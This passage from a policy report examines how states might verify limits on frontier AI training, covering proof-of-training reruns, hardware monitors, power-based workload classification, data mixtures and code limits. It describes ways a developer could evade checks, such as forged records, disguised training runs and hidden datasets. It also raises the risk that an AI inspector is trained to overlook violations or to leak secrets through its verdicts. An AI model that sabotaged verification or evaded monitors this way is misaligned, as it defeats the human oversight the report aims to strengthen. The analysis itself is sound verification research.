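The formula also assumes that the prover cannot predict the verifier's choices, and that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If reruns expose false segments only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. Reruns can also produce false alarms. If hardware noise makes 1% of honest segments fail, a verifier that reruns 300 segments will see at least one failure in 95% of honest runs. One failure is therefore not enough to accuse the prover, and Choi and colleagues suggest rerunning the segment several more times to see whether the declared checkpoint still stands out.

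### Can anyone repeat a frontier run?

Two honest runs with the same code and data usually end with slightly different weights. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends a little on the order of the additions, and thousands of chips working together do not always add in the same order. These differences affect every later step.

Besides hardware noise, the result of repeating a training segment depends on the chip model and on the software that translates the training program into chip instructions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that the credibility of a digital claim usually depends on every layer of hardware and software beneath it. An inspector might have to rebuild the developer's whole system to repeat a segment exactly. The report concedes that highly reproducible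 training may not yet be possible on the most advanced hardware, in which case a developer could blame any mismatch on the equipment.

The verifier can allow for small differences between a rerun and the original records. It can rerun short segments, measure how much honest reruns differ from one another, and set the tolerance accordingly. In the GPT-2 experiments, hardware noise was small compared with the effect of secretly added data. Engineers can also remove some of the randomness. Baker and colleagues think this would add little overhead for inference, but they are less certain about the overhead for training.

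Verification is harder when the verifier and the prover use different hardware. The verifier could keep a small number of the prover's chips, or have the prover adapt its code to the verifier's machines and compare the results. Simulating the prover's chips in software would remove the need to trust them, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would only work for very small checks.

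These replies are convincing for large falsifications but much less so for small ones. Any tolerance wide enough to allow for the noise in an honest run also allows some dishonest changes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions of data and small direct changes to the weights.

Some forged records have also survived reruns. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had defeated schemes based on retraining and that nobody had yet fixed the weakness. A year earlier, Choi and colleagues had claimed that their tests dealt with all the scalable attacks published by then, but they expected others to find new ones. Chang and colleagues designed a scheme that withstood the attacks that had broken its predecessors. But it is meant for a court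 or patent office, which can compare the records of rival claimants and choose the more convincing set, whereas an arms inspector normally has only one set to judge.

The declared code could also be deceptive, looking like ordinary training while doing something else. Baker and colleagues propose that provers submit their code in three standard parts, which compute the model's predictions and their error, compute the gradient, and update the weights. The verifier could replace the gradient part with its own version and limit the update part to, for example, 10,000 characters of Python. It could then concentrate on the part that computes the predictions, where a prover would have the most room to hide something.

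### Accounting for undeclared runs

Even a perfect proof of training covers only the runs that the prover declares. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, such proofs mainly help check that declarations are accurate. The verifier must still rule out large undeclared uses of AI chips, in known data centers or hidden ones. A prover that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the system, so good records of one run provide little assurance if another run could go undetected.

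In a known data center, the verifier can compare how long the chips were active with how long the declared work should have taken. Suppose a run needs $10^{25}$ operations and each chip can do at most $10^{15}$ a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If they average 50%, it takes about 5.6 million. If the prover declares 6.9 million chip-hours but the verifier believes 5.6 million should have been enough, a fifth of the time is unexplained. The cause could be inefficient software or a second run of at least $2\times10^{24}$ operations.

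Baker and colleagues note that actual efficiency ranges from below 1% of peak to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. Measurements of power, temperature and data traffic could narrow the uncertainty, and power readings may also help to distinguish training from inference. The accounts would also have to include failed runs, such as the Apertus team's abandoned first attempt. This accounting is therefore better at ruling out a second run of similar size than a much smaller one.

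A verifier could also require every model that runs on a large scale to have a declared training history. If inspectors found a model without one, they would know that the declarations were incomplete, even if they could not tell where the model had been trained. To guard against hidden data centers, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, though chips already in circulation would be harder to trace.

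### Hardware that could do the checking

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three depend on people, such as whistleblowers, and three on hardware. Each could in principle cover both declared and undeclared uses. None of the hardware layers was ready when they published their paper in July 2025, although parts of each existed.

| Hardware layer | How it would work | What existed in July 2025 | What still needed research |
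|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign a record of the code, data and model they ran | Security features on some leading chips; a limited open-source system for signing records | Protection against tampering by a state; ways to recognise disguised models and data |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Network equipment between servers that engineers could modify | Taps on the faster links between individual chips; a way to work out from the traffic which program ran |
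| Power and other physical sensors, combined with reruns | The verifier compares total chip activity with the declared work and reruns samples of it | Basic sensors; rerun experiments on small models | Better estimates of computing from physical readings; stronger tests for forged records; computers that both sides trust |

The chip layer builds on confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties put encrypted data into a program they have all inspected. The chip runs the program and signs the result without revealing any party's data to the others. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging for cooperation between willing partners, but a state trying to deceive an inspector would have physical control of the chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in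 its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technology. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Network taps would not rely on the prover's chips, but at the speeds Baker and colleagues consider, a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. The taps would therefore have to store only random samples or analyse the data as it passed. It is harder to determine from this traffic whether the machines ran only the declared program, a problem Baker and colleagues call unsolved.

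Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the timetable, judging that states could not verify compliance with rules about data center computations in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort. They describe two routes, one using confidential computing and the other trusted network equipment. In both, the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. The prover later takes the full record to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. Computers there confirm that the record matches the commitment and run the verifier's tests, and only the results leave the building. A commitment made during training would stop the prover from rewriting its records afterwards, while letting it keep them secret until the inspection.

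Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier could see the prover's weights, data and code and would keep them secret. No government is likely to trust a rival with that access. The neutral data center would solve this problem, and Baker and colleagues describe how two parties that distrust each other might share one. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, while the prover would control the room around them, block radio signals and search people as they left.

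Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might build and install new network devices after as little as several months of focused work, while new security features inside chips would take years to become common. They also warn that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to a machine can undermine any controls built into it. Both approaches therefore need continuous monitoring of the hardware as well as good cryptography.

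Using both at once would help, since a cheat would have to defeat two systems. Harack and colleagues give the example of a prover that could evade one system 20% of the time and another 5% of the time. It would evade both only 1% of the time, provided that the systems' weaknesses were unrelated. That might not hold if, for instance, the same corrupt technicians had access to both.

A purely mathematical proof would remove much of the need to trust hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a prover could show, without revealing the data, that it had carried out a calculation correctly. The verifier would need to trust only its own computer to check the proof. However, in 2023 Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of an entire training run possible in principle but far too slow in practice. Both routes that Harack and colleagues describe rely on trusted hardware instead.

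If these methods worked as intended, an inspector would know which code ran, on which data and how many chips, and which weights came out. The checks would not establish why the developer did the run, so a developer trying to automate AI research could declare its run truthfully and pass every one. A developer without that aim could fail them because it was protecting a trade secret or had lost its files.

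## What training code and logs reveal

Once inspectors have confirmed that the records are genuine, they can read the code and logs. Baker and colleagues use "code" mainly for the algorithms that train a model, meaning its architecture, the method that adjusts its weights (the optimiser) and the numerical settings that engineers fix in advance. The logs record what happened when the program ran. The table lists judgments, based on how training works, about whether each item would look different in an attempt to automate AI research.

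| Record | What the inspector learns | Would a bid look different? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The model's size, the length of text it can handle and the cost of running it | Hardly. Long tasks and cheap copies suit research agents, but paying programmers want them too |
| Objective | Whether training rewards predicting text, imitating examples or scoring well on tasks | Not in the formula, though perhaps in the tasks |
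| Optimiser | How each error changes the weights | No |
| Planned compute | The scale and cost of the run | No |
| Number of stages | Which skills the developer trains separately and how it merges them | Slightly, if one stage trains a specialist in AI research |
| Loss curves | How fast the model learned and where training went wrong | No, though an unusually fast fall may point to a new method |
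| Job schedules and chip-hours | The order, size and priority of jobs | Slightly, if the developer moves chips from customers to its own research |
| Who launched each job | Whether a person or a program started it | Yes, if programs start nearly everything without a person deciding |

In reinforcement learning, the objective in the training code reveals little about a run's purpose because it is little more than a general instruction to strengthen whatever scores well. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training tasks each carry a label for the type of checker they need. A gateway sends the model's answer to the right checker, which runs on a separate cluster. An inspector reading the training program would find the gateway and the labels, but would have to open the tasks themselves to see whether the model was learning to repair a shop's website or to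 design an experiment.

Job logs are too long to read by hand. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a public dataset of 880,000 job records from the Shanghai AI Lab over six months of 2023, or roughly 4,800 a day. A program could add up the chip-hours and show how the developer divided its machines between customers, large training runs and small experiments. A sudden shift towards internal research would be worth asking about, but a company also needs more chips for research when preparing its next product.

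The most informative log entry is probably the account that launched each job. If AI agents submitted every job and no person changed the settings between experiments, the log would be good evidence that the developer had already automated its research. A mixed log would be hard to interpret, because commercial developers also let agents launch runs, and an agent may work under the account of the person who started it. The log is also a record of how the developer made the model, and the inspector wants to know what the model is for. If people built the first automated researcher by hand, the log would list only jobs launched by people, even though the model was meant to automate research.

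### Code review and the search for new methods

A frontier developer has far more code than a few visiting experts could check, so Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers having an AI check it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists this among 28 ways governments might verify an international ban on research that advances frontier AI. The AI would screen all production and research code at the organisations most able to break the ban, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings that bear on compliance, such as that a piece of code implements a new training algorithm and is therefore prohibited research.

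Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security holes, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them for verification. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the right review took place every time. The reviewing AI would need to understand the code, resist jailbreaks (inputs that cause a model to ignore its instructions), and not try to sabotage the verification.

Scher deliberately leaves open what research an agreement should restrict, but a reviewer needs a definition. An AI reviewer might be able to judge whether code "implements a new training algorithm". If the definition were "intended to automate AI research", the AI would face the same ambiguity in the code as a human expert.

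A narrower proposal covers only training on monitored clusters. Developers would submit all the code for that training, and reviewers would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Scher has in mind a group that does restricted research on a small, secret cluster and then wants a much larger one to train a powerful model with the results. If all the large clusters are monitored, the group cannot use its discovery on them without submitting it for review. It could still train on secret chips, but most plausible agreements would keep it from using its new methods in the largest data centers.

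This review would detect someone scaling up a newly found method. That would violate the ban Scher has in mind, whatever the run's purpose. Without such a ban, new methods are normal. DeepSeek, for example, built its own mechanism for recovering from jumps in the loss, which a developer could want without planning to automate research. Companies that sell models compete by finding better methods, so new methods should appear about as often in their runs as in bids.

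An attempt to train an automated researcher could also pass the review, because the developer could do it without a new post-training algorithm, just as DeepSeek improved V4.1-Flash without one. Reviewers would also need a list of known methods, and the leading developers keep many of theirs secret. Unless those companies disclosed their methods when the agreement began, reviewers would flag old trade secrets as new research.

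### What chip activity can distinguish

Inspectors who cannot see the code can still get some idea of what kind of job is running from measurements such as power, memory use and network traffic. This is called workload classification, and it works because different calculations strain different parts of the machine. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) groups operations by whether arithmetic, memory or communication between machines limits their speed. Heavy arithmetic pushes chips towards their power limit, while communication typically does not.

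A model answering a question makes only a forward pass, the calculation from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Training then updates the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found this update particularly recognisable. They expect memory speed to limit it, making its signal weaker than those of the other steps. During training in a large cluster, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole facility's power use rises and falls at that pace. Answering customers' requests doesn't produce this steady rhythm, because the requests arrive at different times.

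Three studies from 2026 measured how well a classifier can use these differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that the chips themselves report, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfer. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of an entire data center and searched its readings for the repeating pattern of training.

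| Study | Data | Result without disguise | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else | 43–87% detection of the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detection of three disguises and 48–88% of a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
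| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of training detected, with false alarms in 1% of recordings | As little as 27% of recordings detected, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

Disguising a training run slows it down or requires more computing. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The fourth hides small updates, which change only a fraction of the model, between long stretches of ordinary inference. In the simulations, an operator could obscure the rhythm of training by varying the amount of work in each step. When Kimpson and colleagues tried this on a small real model, the model needed 93% to 267% more computing to learn as much.

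An operator who controls the software could forge the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, so their method needs tamper-resistant hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem but tested only one chip. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a real data center. Their method could also wrongly flag other work with a regular cycle, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions.

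Even so, a positive result can be strong evidence of training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training and raised false alarms on 3.1% of other work, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. That would help an inspector check a data center that claims only to serve customers. But it wouldn't help the inspector distinguish a commercial run from a bid, because both involve training.

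The three studies classified training by technique, such as training the whole model or only a small part of it, and none tried to distinguish one purpose from another. Baker and colleagues consider classification too coarse for rules against specific types of development, and Scher expects that most realistic restrictions on research would be hard to enforce this way.

### Reinforcement learning, where training looks like inference

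Reinforcement learning complicates even the distinction between training and inference, because much of a run consists of inference. *Jet-RL* (2026) reports that generating the model's attempts at its tasks, called rollouts, gradually comes to dominate the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) reports that developers often generate rollouts with the same software that serves customers.

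The chips may even divide the work permanently. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a run in which a small group of machines updated the weights while a larger group generated the attempts, and the split stayed fixed throughout. A classifier applied to one machine at a time might correctly label most of the cluster as inference but miss that those machines were part of a training run. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their types of training, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

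An inspector could use some clues to tell training rollouts from customer requests. Gholipour et al. note that rollouts start from a batch of tasks the trainer already holds, whereas customer requests arrive from outside. The same tasks also recur in later rounds. Network traffic may be more revealing, because the Mellum2 trainer sent new weights to the inference machines after its updates. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a complete copy at two bytes per parameter would be 3.2 terabytes. Regular transfers of that size would be hard to explain as customer service, although a developer could compress them or send only the changes.

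These clues might reveal that reinforcement learning was under way, but a company training a better coding assistant would produce them too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that rules will no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference, as the two converge and models gain more ability from extra computing during use.

### Assurance against secrecy

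Training code reveals nearly everything about how a developer trains its models, whereas power readings reveal little. A page of settings may sum up months of experiments that a rival could skip by reading it. Governments would also worry that inspecting the code could expose military projects that share a cluster with commercial work.

Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so on-site inspections would have helped verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but they would also have made spying easier. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

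A 2026 article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, an online security policy magazine, retold this history. The article's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the size, monitors might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the run itself. A rival could use the answers to work out how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work.

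Limiting the information would protect those secrets but leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents could use to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI does not remove this conflict, because a system that is better at finding a forbidden run in the data is also better at extracting secrets from it, including from data that monitors stored years earlier.

The article requires "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can check what monitors collected, kept and disclosed. The article concedes that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a state. It would be harder when verifying a training run's purpose than its size, because inspectors would want the code, the tasks and possibly internal plans.

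The AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed could avoid this problem, since it would read everything and release only a verdict. Baker and colleagues compare it with fixed software tests and human auditors. The tests are predictable, but their designers have to foresee what to look for. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they remember it afterwards. An AI auditor could also follow up, and its operators could then wipe its memory, although Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI will be capable and reliable enough.

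Reporting only a yes or no verdict protects very well against theft. Each verdict carries one bit of information, so daily verdicts on 100 data centers would total less than 5 kilobytes a year, far too little to smuggle out a model. But a single bit can still be valuable if the verifier chooses the question, such as whether a run uses a particular unpublished method. The prover could demand to see the tests in advance, but Baker and colleagues note that this would make it easier to cheat on them. A series of verdicts might also show when new runs begin, especially to a rival that combined them with satellite images and power data.

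The verdict would also be hard to act on. If the inspector reported a violation, the accused government could deny it, and the evidence would be code that no outsider was allowed to see. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors receive a fixed amount of further information, such as which part of a declaration needs closer scrutiny. This would reveal a little more but make an accusation easier to investigate.

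### Who would trust an AI inspector?

The prover would worry that the inspector might leak its secrets or accuse it falsely, while the verifier would worry that the prover had tampered with the inspector, tricked it or shown it only some of the records. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) notes that automated inspectors in general can pass a system that breaks the rules if they never receive the incriminating facts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one remedy for missing records. Network taps would hash and time-stamp all traffic in and out of a data center, so that the verifier could check the declared work against that traffic.

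Choosing the inspector would also be difficult. The models best able to understand frontier code are probably frontier models, and the companies under inspection make them. China would have reason to distrust an American model, and the United States a Chinese one, since a developer might have trained its model to overlook certain violations or to pass information through the pattern of its verdicts. Baker and colleagues think the parties being inspected may find it easier to trust a third party, though it might take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. A third party would also still need to obtain a model to do the inspecting.

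Each government could supply an inspector, and both inspectors could read the same records inside a facility that releases only their verdicts. Agreement between them would be more convincing than either verdict alone, provided they did not share blind spots. If they disagreed, each government would probably believe its own inspector.

The best reason to trust an inspector would be its performance on cases with known answers. Experts from both sides could plant violations in some code samples, mix them with innocent ones and count the inspector's mistakes. This test is feasible for a definite rule, such as a ban on new training algorithms, because the people who wrote the samples know which ones break it.

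It is much less feasible for purpose. With bids at 5% of large runs, as before, 95% of an inspector's accusations would be right only if it wrongly accused no more than about one in 400 commercial runs. To demonstrate such a low error rate with 95% confidence, it would have to clear about 1,200 commercial runs without a single mistake:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{400}\right)^{1200}\approx 0.05$$

Developers have probably not completed that many frontier runs between them, and without any confirmed bids, no one can measure how many the inspector would catch. Testers could invent bids, but a high score on those would show only that the inspector and the testers agree on what a bid looks like.

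## What the mixture of training data reveals

An inspector who found nothing unusual in a run's code would look at the data next. A model tends to get better at whatever its training text contains, so a developer building an automated AI researcher might choose different text from one building a product to sell. The training program needs an exact proportion for each kind of text, so every developer has a record of these proportions, known as the data mixture.

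### How developers set a mixture

A mixture is a list of sources with a weight for each. In a run of $R$ tokens, a source with weight $p_i$ supplies $p_iR$ of them. If the source contains only $N_i$ tokens, the model may have to read it more than once:

$$\text{passes}_i=\frac{p_i R}{N_i}$$

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, describes a training mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 6.89%, or about 409 billion, were code from the hosting site GitHub. The institute had only 137 billion tokens of this code, so it trained the model on them about three times. Because text loses value with repetition, the institute avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. A source's share of a mixture therefore depends on how much good text was available as well as on what the developer wanted.

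In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how the institute chose its weights. They train a "swarm" of small models, each on a different mixture, and test them on mathematics, code and general questions. They then fit a statistical model that predicts how well any other mixture would do, and choose the mixture with the best predicted results within the limits on repetition. For Olmo 3, each small model had 30 million parameters and read 3 billion tokens. Models this small are good enough because mixtures rank in much the same order on them as on a model with 1 billion parameters.

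Developers often finish pre-training with a shorter stage of selected text. They also add synthetic data, which is text that another model has written or reworked. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, account for both, source by source. Their model, Soofi S, comes from a publicly funded German consortium that trained it on about 27 trillion tokens in the spring of 2026. A short last phase taught it to handle long documents. The two main phases had these mixtures:

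| Type of text | First phase (about 20 trillion tokens) | Second phase (about 6.6 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| Code | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning and science problems | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| Academic and encyclopedic text | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| German | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Examples of instructions and answers | 3.5% | 8.5% |

The code row covers very different kinds of material. Its largest source in the first phase is code from ordinary web pages, together with the tutorials and discussions around it. The row also includes synthetic reviews of real programs, dialogues that explain them, and translations from one programming language to another.

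### Shares and intended abilities

The German row, for example, shows a mixture that reveals what its developer wanted. Soofi S follows an open design from Nvidia, whose own mixture was 5% multilingual text. Droste and colleagues gave a larger share to German alone. They repeated some of the best German web text more than eight times and added machine translations because there was too little good German text. Hardly anyone would go to this trouble unless they wanted a model that is good at German.

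The share of code is much less informative, because almost every developer wants some code. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share in general-purpose models at 10–30%, although Olmo 3 has less. Soofi S was meant to be good at two human languages, yet it had the best combined code scores of the 16 open models its developers compared. The Allen Institute's search for a good general mixture sharply raised the weight of web pages about science and software development. A specialised aim may also barely show in the mixture. Web pages were still the largest source for *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and for agents that search for information.

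Averages over a whole run can also hide the part that matters most. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a last pre-training stage of about 20 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the total. The developers tried four mixtures for this stage. One with broad, general text raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 62.8 to 64.5. The mixture they chose, which was heavy on mathematics and code, raised it to 81.5 and raised the score on a programming test from 55.0 to 65.7. Much of this gain made up for losses in the previous stage, when both scores had fallen. Still, changing the mixture for a tiny fraction of the text made a large difference, so an inspector would need the mixture for each stage separately.

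The records of how a developer chose its data may reveal more than the share of each type of data in the mixture. For one later stage, the Instella team had a model explain each wrong answer given by the model being trained and describe the training data that would help. Another model turned these explanations into search queries, which a program used to select examples. Such queries list the abilities the developer wanted. Queries for examples of how to design an AI experiment would be better evidence of an interest in automated research than any percentage of code. The tests a developer uses to compare mixtures also show which abilities it wanted. But a company might want a model that can design AI experiments for a product sold to customers who train their own models.

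### Does code improve general reasoning?

If code makes a model better at everything, a developer with no interest in programming will still train on a lot of it. The first experiments suggested that code does help with more than programming. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with two models trained on text alone, one of the same size and one with 13 billion parameters. The model trained on code did better than both on most of the reasoning tests, including tests of logic, law and science.

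An experiment of this kind can add code to the text or replace some of the text with code. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) tried both, because adding code also adds training. Replacement is more relevant to a developer with a fixed budget. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) kept the total fixed and got the best overall results with about 25% code, according to a summary by Zhao and colleagues. Above 75%, the model's factual knowledge suffered badly. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and found that 15–25% code was best for reasoning in ordinary language.

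*The Magic Correlations* (2026) later found more exceptions across nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among models with 1 billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of everyday physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Nine mixtures are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that the benefit of code depends on the task.

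Zhao and colleagues challenge the original claim more directly. They built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanation. Then they trained models with and without the standalone programs, replacing the missing programs with more of the other data. The models trained with programs were much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on average in mathematics. The loss was concentrated in hard problems. Scores barely changed on GSM8K but fell 47.16% on a set of olympiad problems. Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from the explanations around it, partly because some of those studies counted web markup as code.

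This disagreement makes little difference to an inspector trying to identify a bid. If the earlier studies are right, nearly every developer has a reason to include a lot of code. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a large share of standalone programs suggests that the developer wanted programming ability in particular. That would help to distinguish a coding model from a general chatbot, but not a bid from a commercial coding assistant. Suppose 90% of bids and 80% of commercial runs use more than 10% code. Finding more than 10% code in a run would then raise the probability that it is a bid from 5% to only 5.6%.

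### A limit of 5% code

An agreement could limit the amount of code in the training data regardless of why the developer wants it. Scher suggests, as an example, a rule to keep AI systems from becoming able to do AI research. It would allow at most 5% coding tokens in the training data and require the finished model to score below a ceiling on tests of AI research. Inspectors would identify the data and classify it as code or non-code.

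The result would depend heavily on the definition of code. Zhao and colleagues count a file as code only if it aims to solve a programming problem and code makes up more than 60% of it after they remove comments and boilerplate. Under that definition, a 1,000-token tutorial with 550 tokens of code would add nothing to the total, whereas a token-by-token count would add 550. Leaving out code from web pages would cut the share of code in Soofi S's first phase from 14.6% to about 9%. The agreement would also have to specify a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because different tokenizers give different counts for the same file.

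Automatic classifiers would mislabel some texts at the boundary between code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise code and ran it on mathematical texts to find well-structured mathematics. It picked out long solutions with indented steps, which an inspector's classifier might count as code. A developer could also hide code from the classifier by having a model rewrite programs as step-by-step prose.

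Even with a perfect count, a 5% limit would allow a developer plenty of code. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, it would allow 750 billion tokens of code, nearly twice as much as in Olmo 3's main mixture. A developer could also dilute its code with other text. Olmo 3's 409 billion tokens of code would be within the limit if the whole mixture were 8.2 trillion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion, which would take about 38% more computing. A limit on the overall share also wouldn't stop a developer from saving all its code for the end of the run.

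The limit would burden ordinary products. Soofi S was trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens of code, about 15% of its total, and the limit would have excluded two-thirds of them. Olmo 3 would also have exceeded the limit. Removing all standalone programs lowered scores on every programming test that Zhao and colleagues used. A partial cut should do less damage, though none of these studies measured a cut from 15% to 5%. The limit would most affect companies that sell coding assistants, because they have the best commercial reason to exceed it. The ceiling on test scores would probably do more than the limit on code to prevent automated research, but it too could rule out a good coding product.

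### Why 90% is easier to check than 100%

Baker and colleagues say their methods should be able to verify compliance with a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering 100%. A single forbidden document would break the 100% rule, whereas breaking the 90% rule in a run of 15 trillion tokens would require training on more than 1.5 trillion tokens of forbidden text, which takes a lot of computing.

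Neither rule would cover a specialised set of 1 billion tokens, which would make up less than 0.01% of the run. Training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro on it would take about $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 200 chip-hours at 40% of an H100's peak speed. The whole pre-training run would take almost 7 million.

Random sampling has the same weakness. An inspector who reads 10,000 passages chosen at random from the declared data can estimate a share of around 90% to within about 0.6 percentage points, but has only a 49% chance of seeing even one passage from the specialised set. A program that read everything would do better, but only if the developer had declared the set. Otherwise, the inspector would depend on reruns of the training, which can miss small additions.

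The verifier could narrow the gap by concentrating on the last stage of pre-training. If that stage is as short as Instella's, the verifier could rerun all of it with less than 1% of the full run's computing, and a set hidden there would be a much larger fraction of the text. This would not catch a set that the developer spread thinly over the whole run or used in extra training afterwards. It is also unclear how much 1 billion tokens could add to a model's research ability, since the Instella stage was 20 times as large and aimed at simpler skills.

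### Text that only an AI laboratory has

An inspector would learn more from searching for particular kinds of text than from the broad shares. Synthetic data from a stronger model is the least useful kind to look for, because so many developers use it. Scher suggests that an agreement could limit the amount of AI-generated text, the subjects it covers or the models that may write it, and that inspectors could use detection software to look for it. A strict limit would especially harm languages with little good text of their own, as the German example shows. However, synthetic data that was too good for any known model to have written could be evidence that the developer has an undeclared one.

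Records of agents doing AI research, in which an AI system edits training code, launches a run and reads the results, are only slightly better evidence. Any company whose researchers use agents accumulates them, as OpenAI does, and they are good training material for a commercial coding agent. Soofi S's second phase included public datasets of agent work and software engineering. An inspector should pay more attention if most of a developer's transcripts concerned research on frontier models and few resembled the work its customers do.

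A company's private code for training and testing models is stronger evidence of a run's purpose. Customers might be able to extract the company's methods from a model trained on this code, so the company has a strong reason to keep the code out of a public product. Finding it in the training data would therefore suggest that the model is for internal use. It would not show that the company meant to remove people from its research, since the company might simply want an assistant that knows its systems and saves its engineers time.

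The most revealing text would probably be experiment logs that pair each change researchers tried with its result, including the failures. A model trained on thousands of these might learn to judge which experiments are worth running, which a fully automated researcher would have to do. Few customers need to know what improves a frontier model. Learning from experiment results can still be innocent. The swarm method, for example, already uses a simple statistical model to choose the next mixture from the results of small experiments, and that model can make no other decision. An inspector would be looking for a general-purpose model that had learned from the laboratory's whole research record.

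Such a record could still be small. A hundred thousand experiments at 10,000 tokens each would total 1 billion tokens, which a developer could omit from its declared data with little risk that a sample would reveal it. The developer could also turn the experiments into automatically scored tasks, which would not appear in the pre-training mixture.

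## What reinforcement learning environments reveal

A laboratory that turned its experiment records into automatically scored tasks would keep them as reinforcement learning environments. These are easier to interpret than a data mixture because each one includes an instruction and a program that checks whether the model has carried it out. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers for *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, together with the files or simulated software it acts on. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, the program whose score is the model's reward.

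### Two environments side by side

Fixing bugs is the standard example. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a predecessor of the V4 models, DeepSeek collected millions of problem reports from GitHub, each paired with its fix. An agent built on the model installed the software each program needed and ran the tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. A developer could build the same kind of environment from a paying customer's repository.

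Another public example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to speed up training code. Contestants try to train a tiny language model to a fixed loss on eight AI chips as fast as possible. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the contest as an environment. The agent reads the task and proposes changes, and a second model writes them into the code. One of the trained agent's edits added a faster routine for the chips and made the learning rate rise gradually at the start of training.

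| What the inspector finds | Fixing a customer's bug | Speeding up training code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find out why refunded orders still count towards monthly sales, and repair it | Change this script so that the model reaches a loss of 3.28 sooner |
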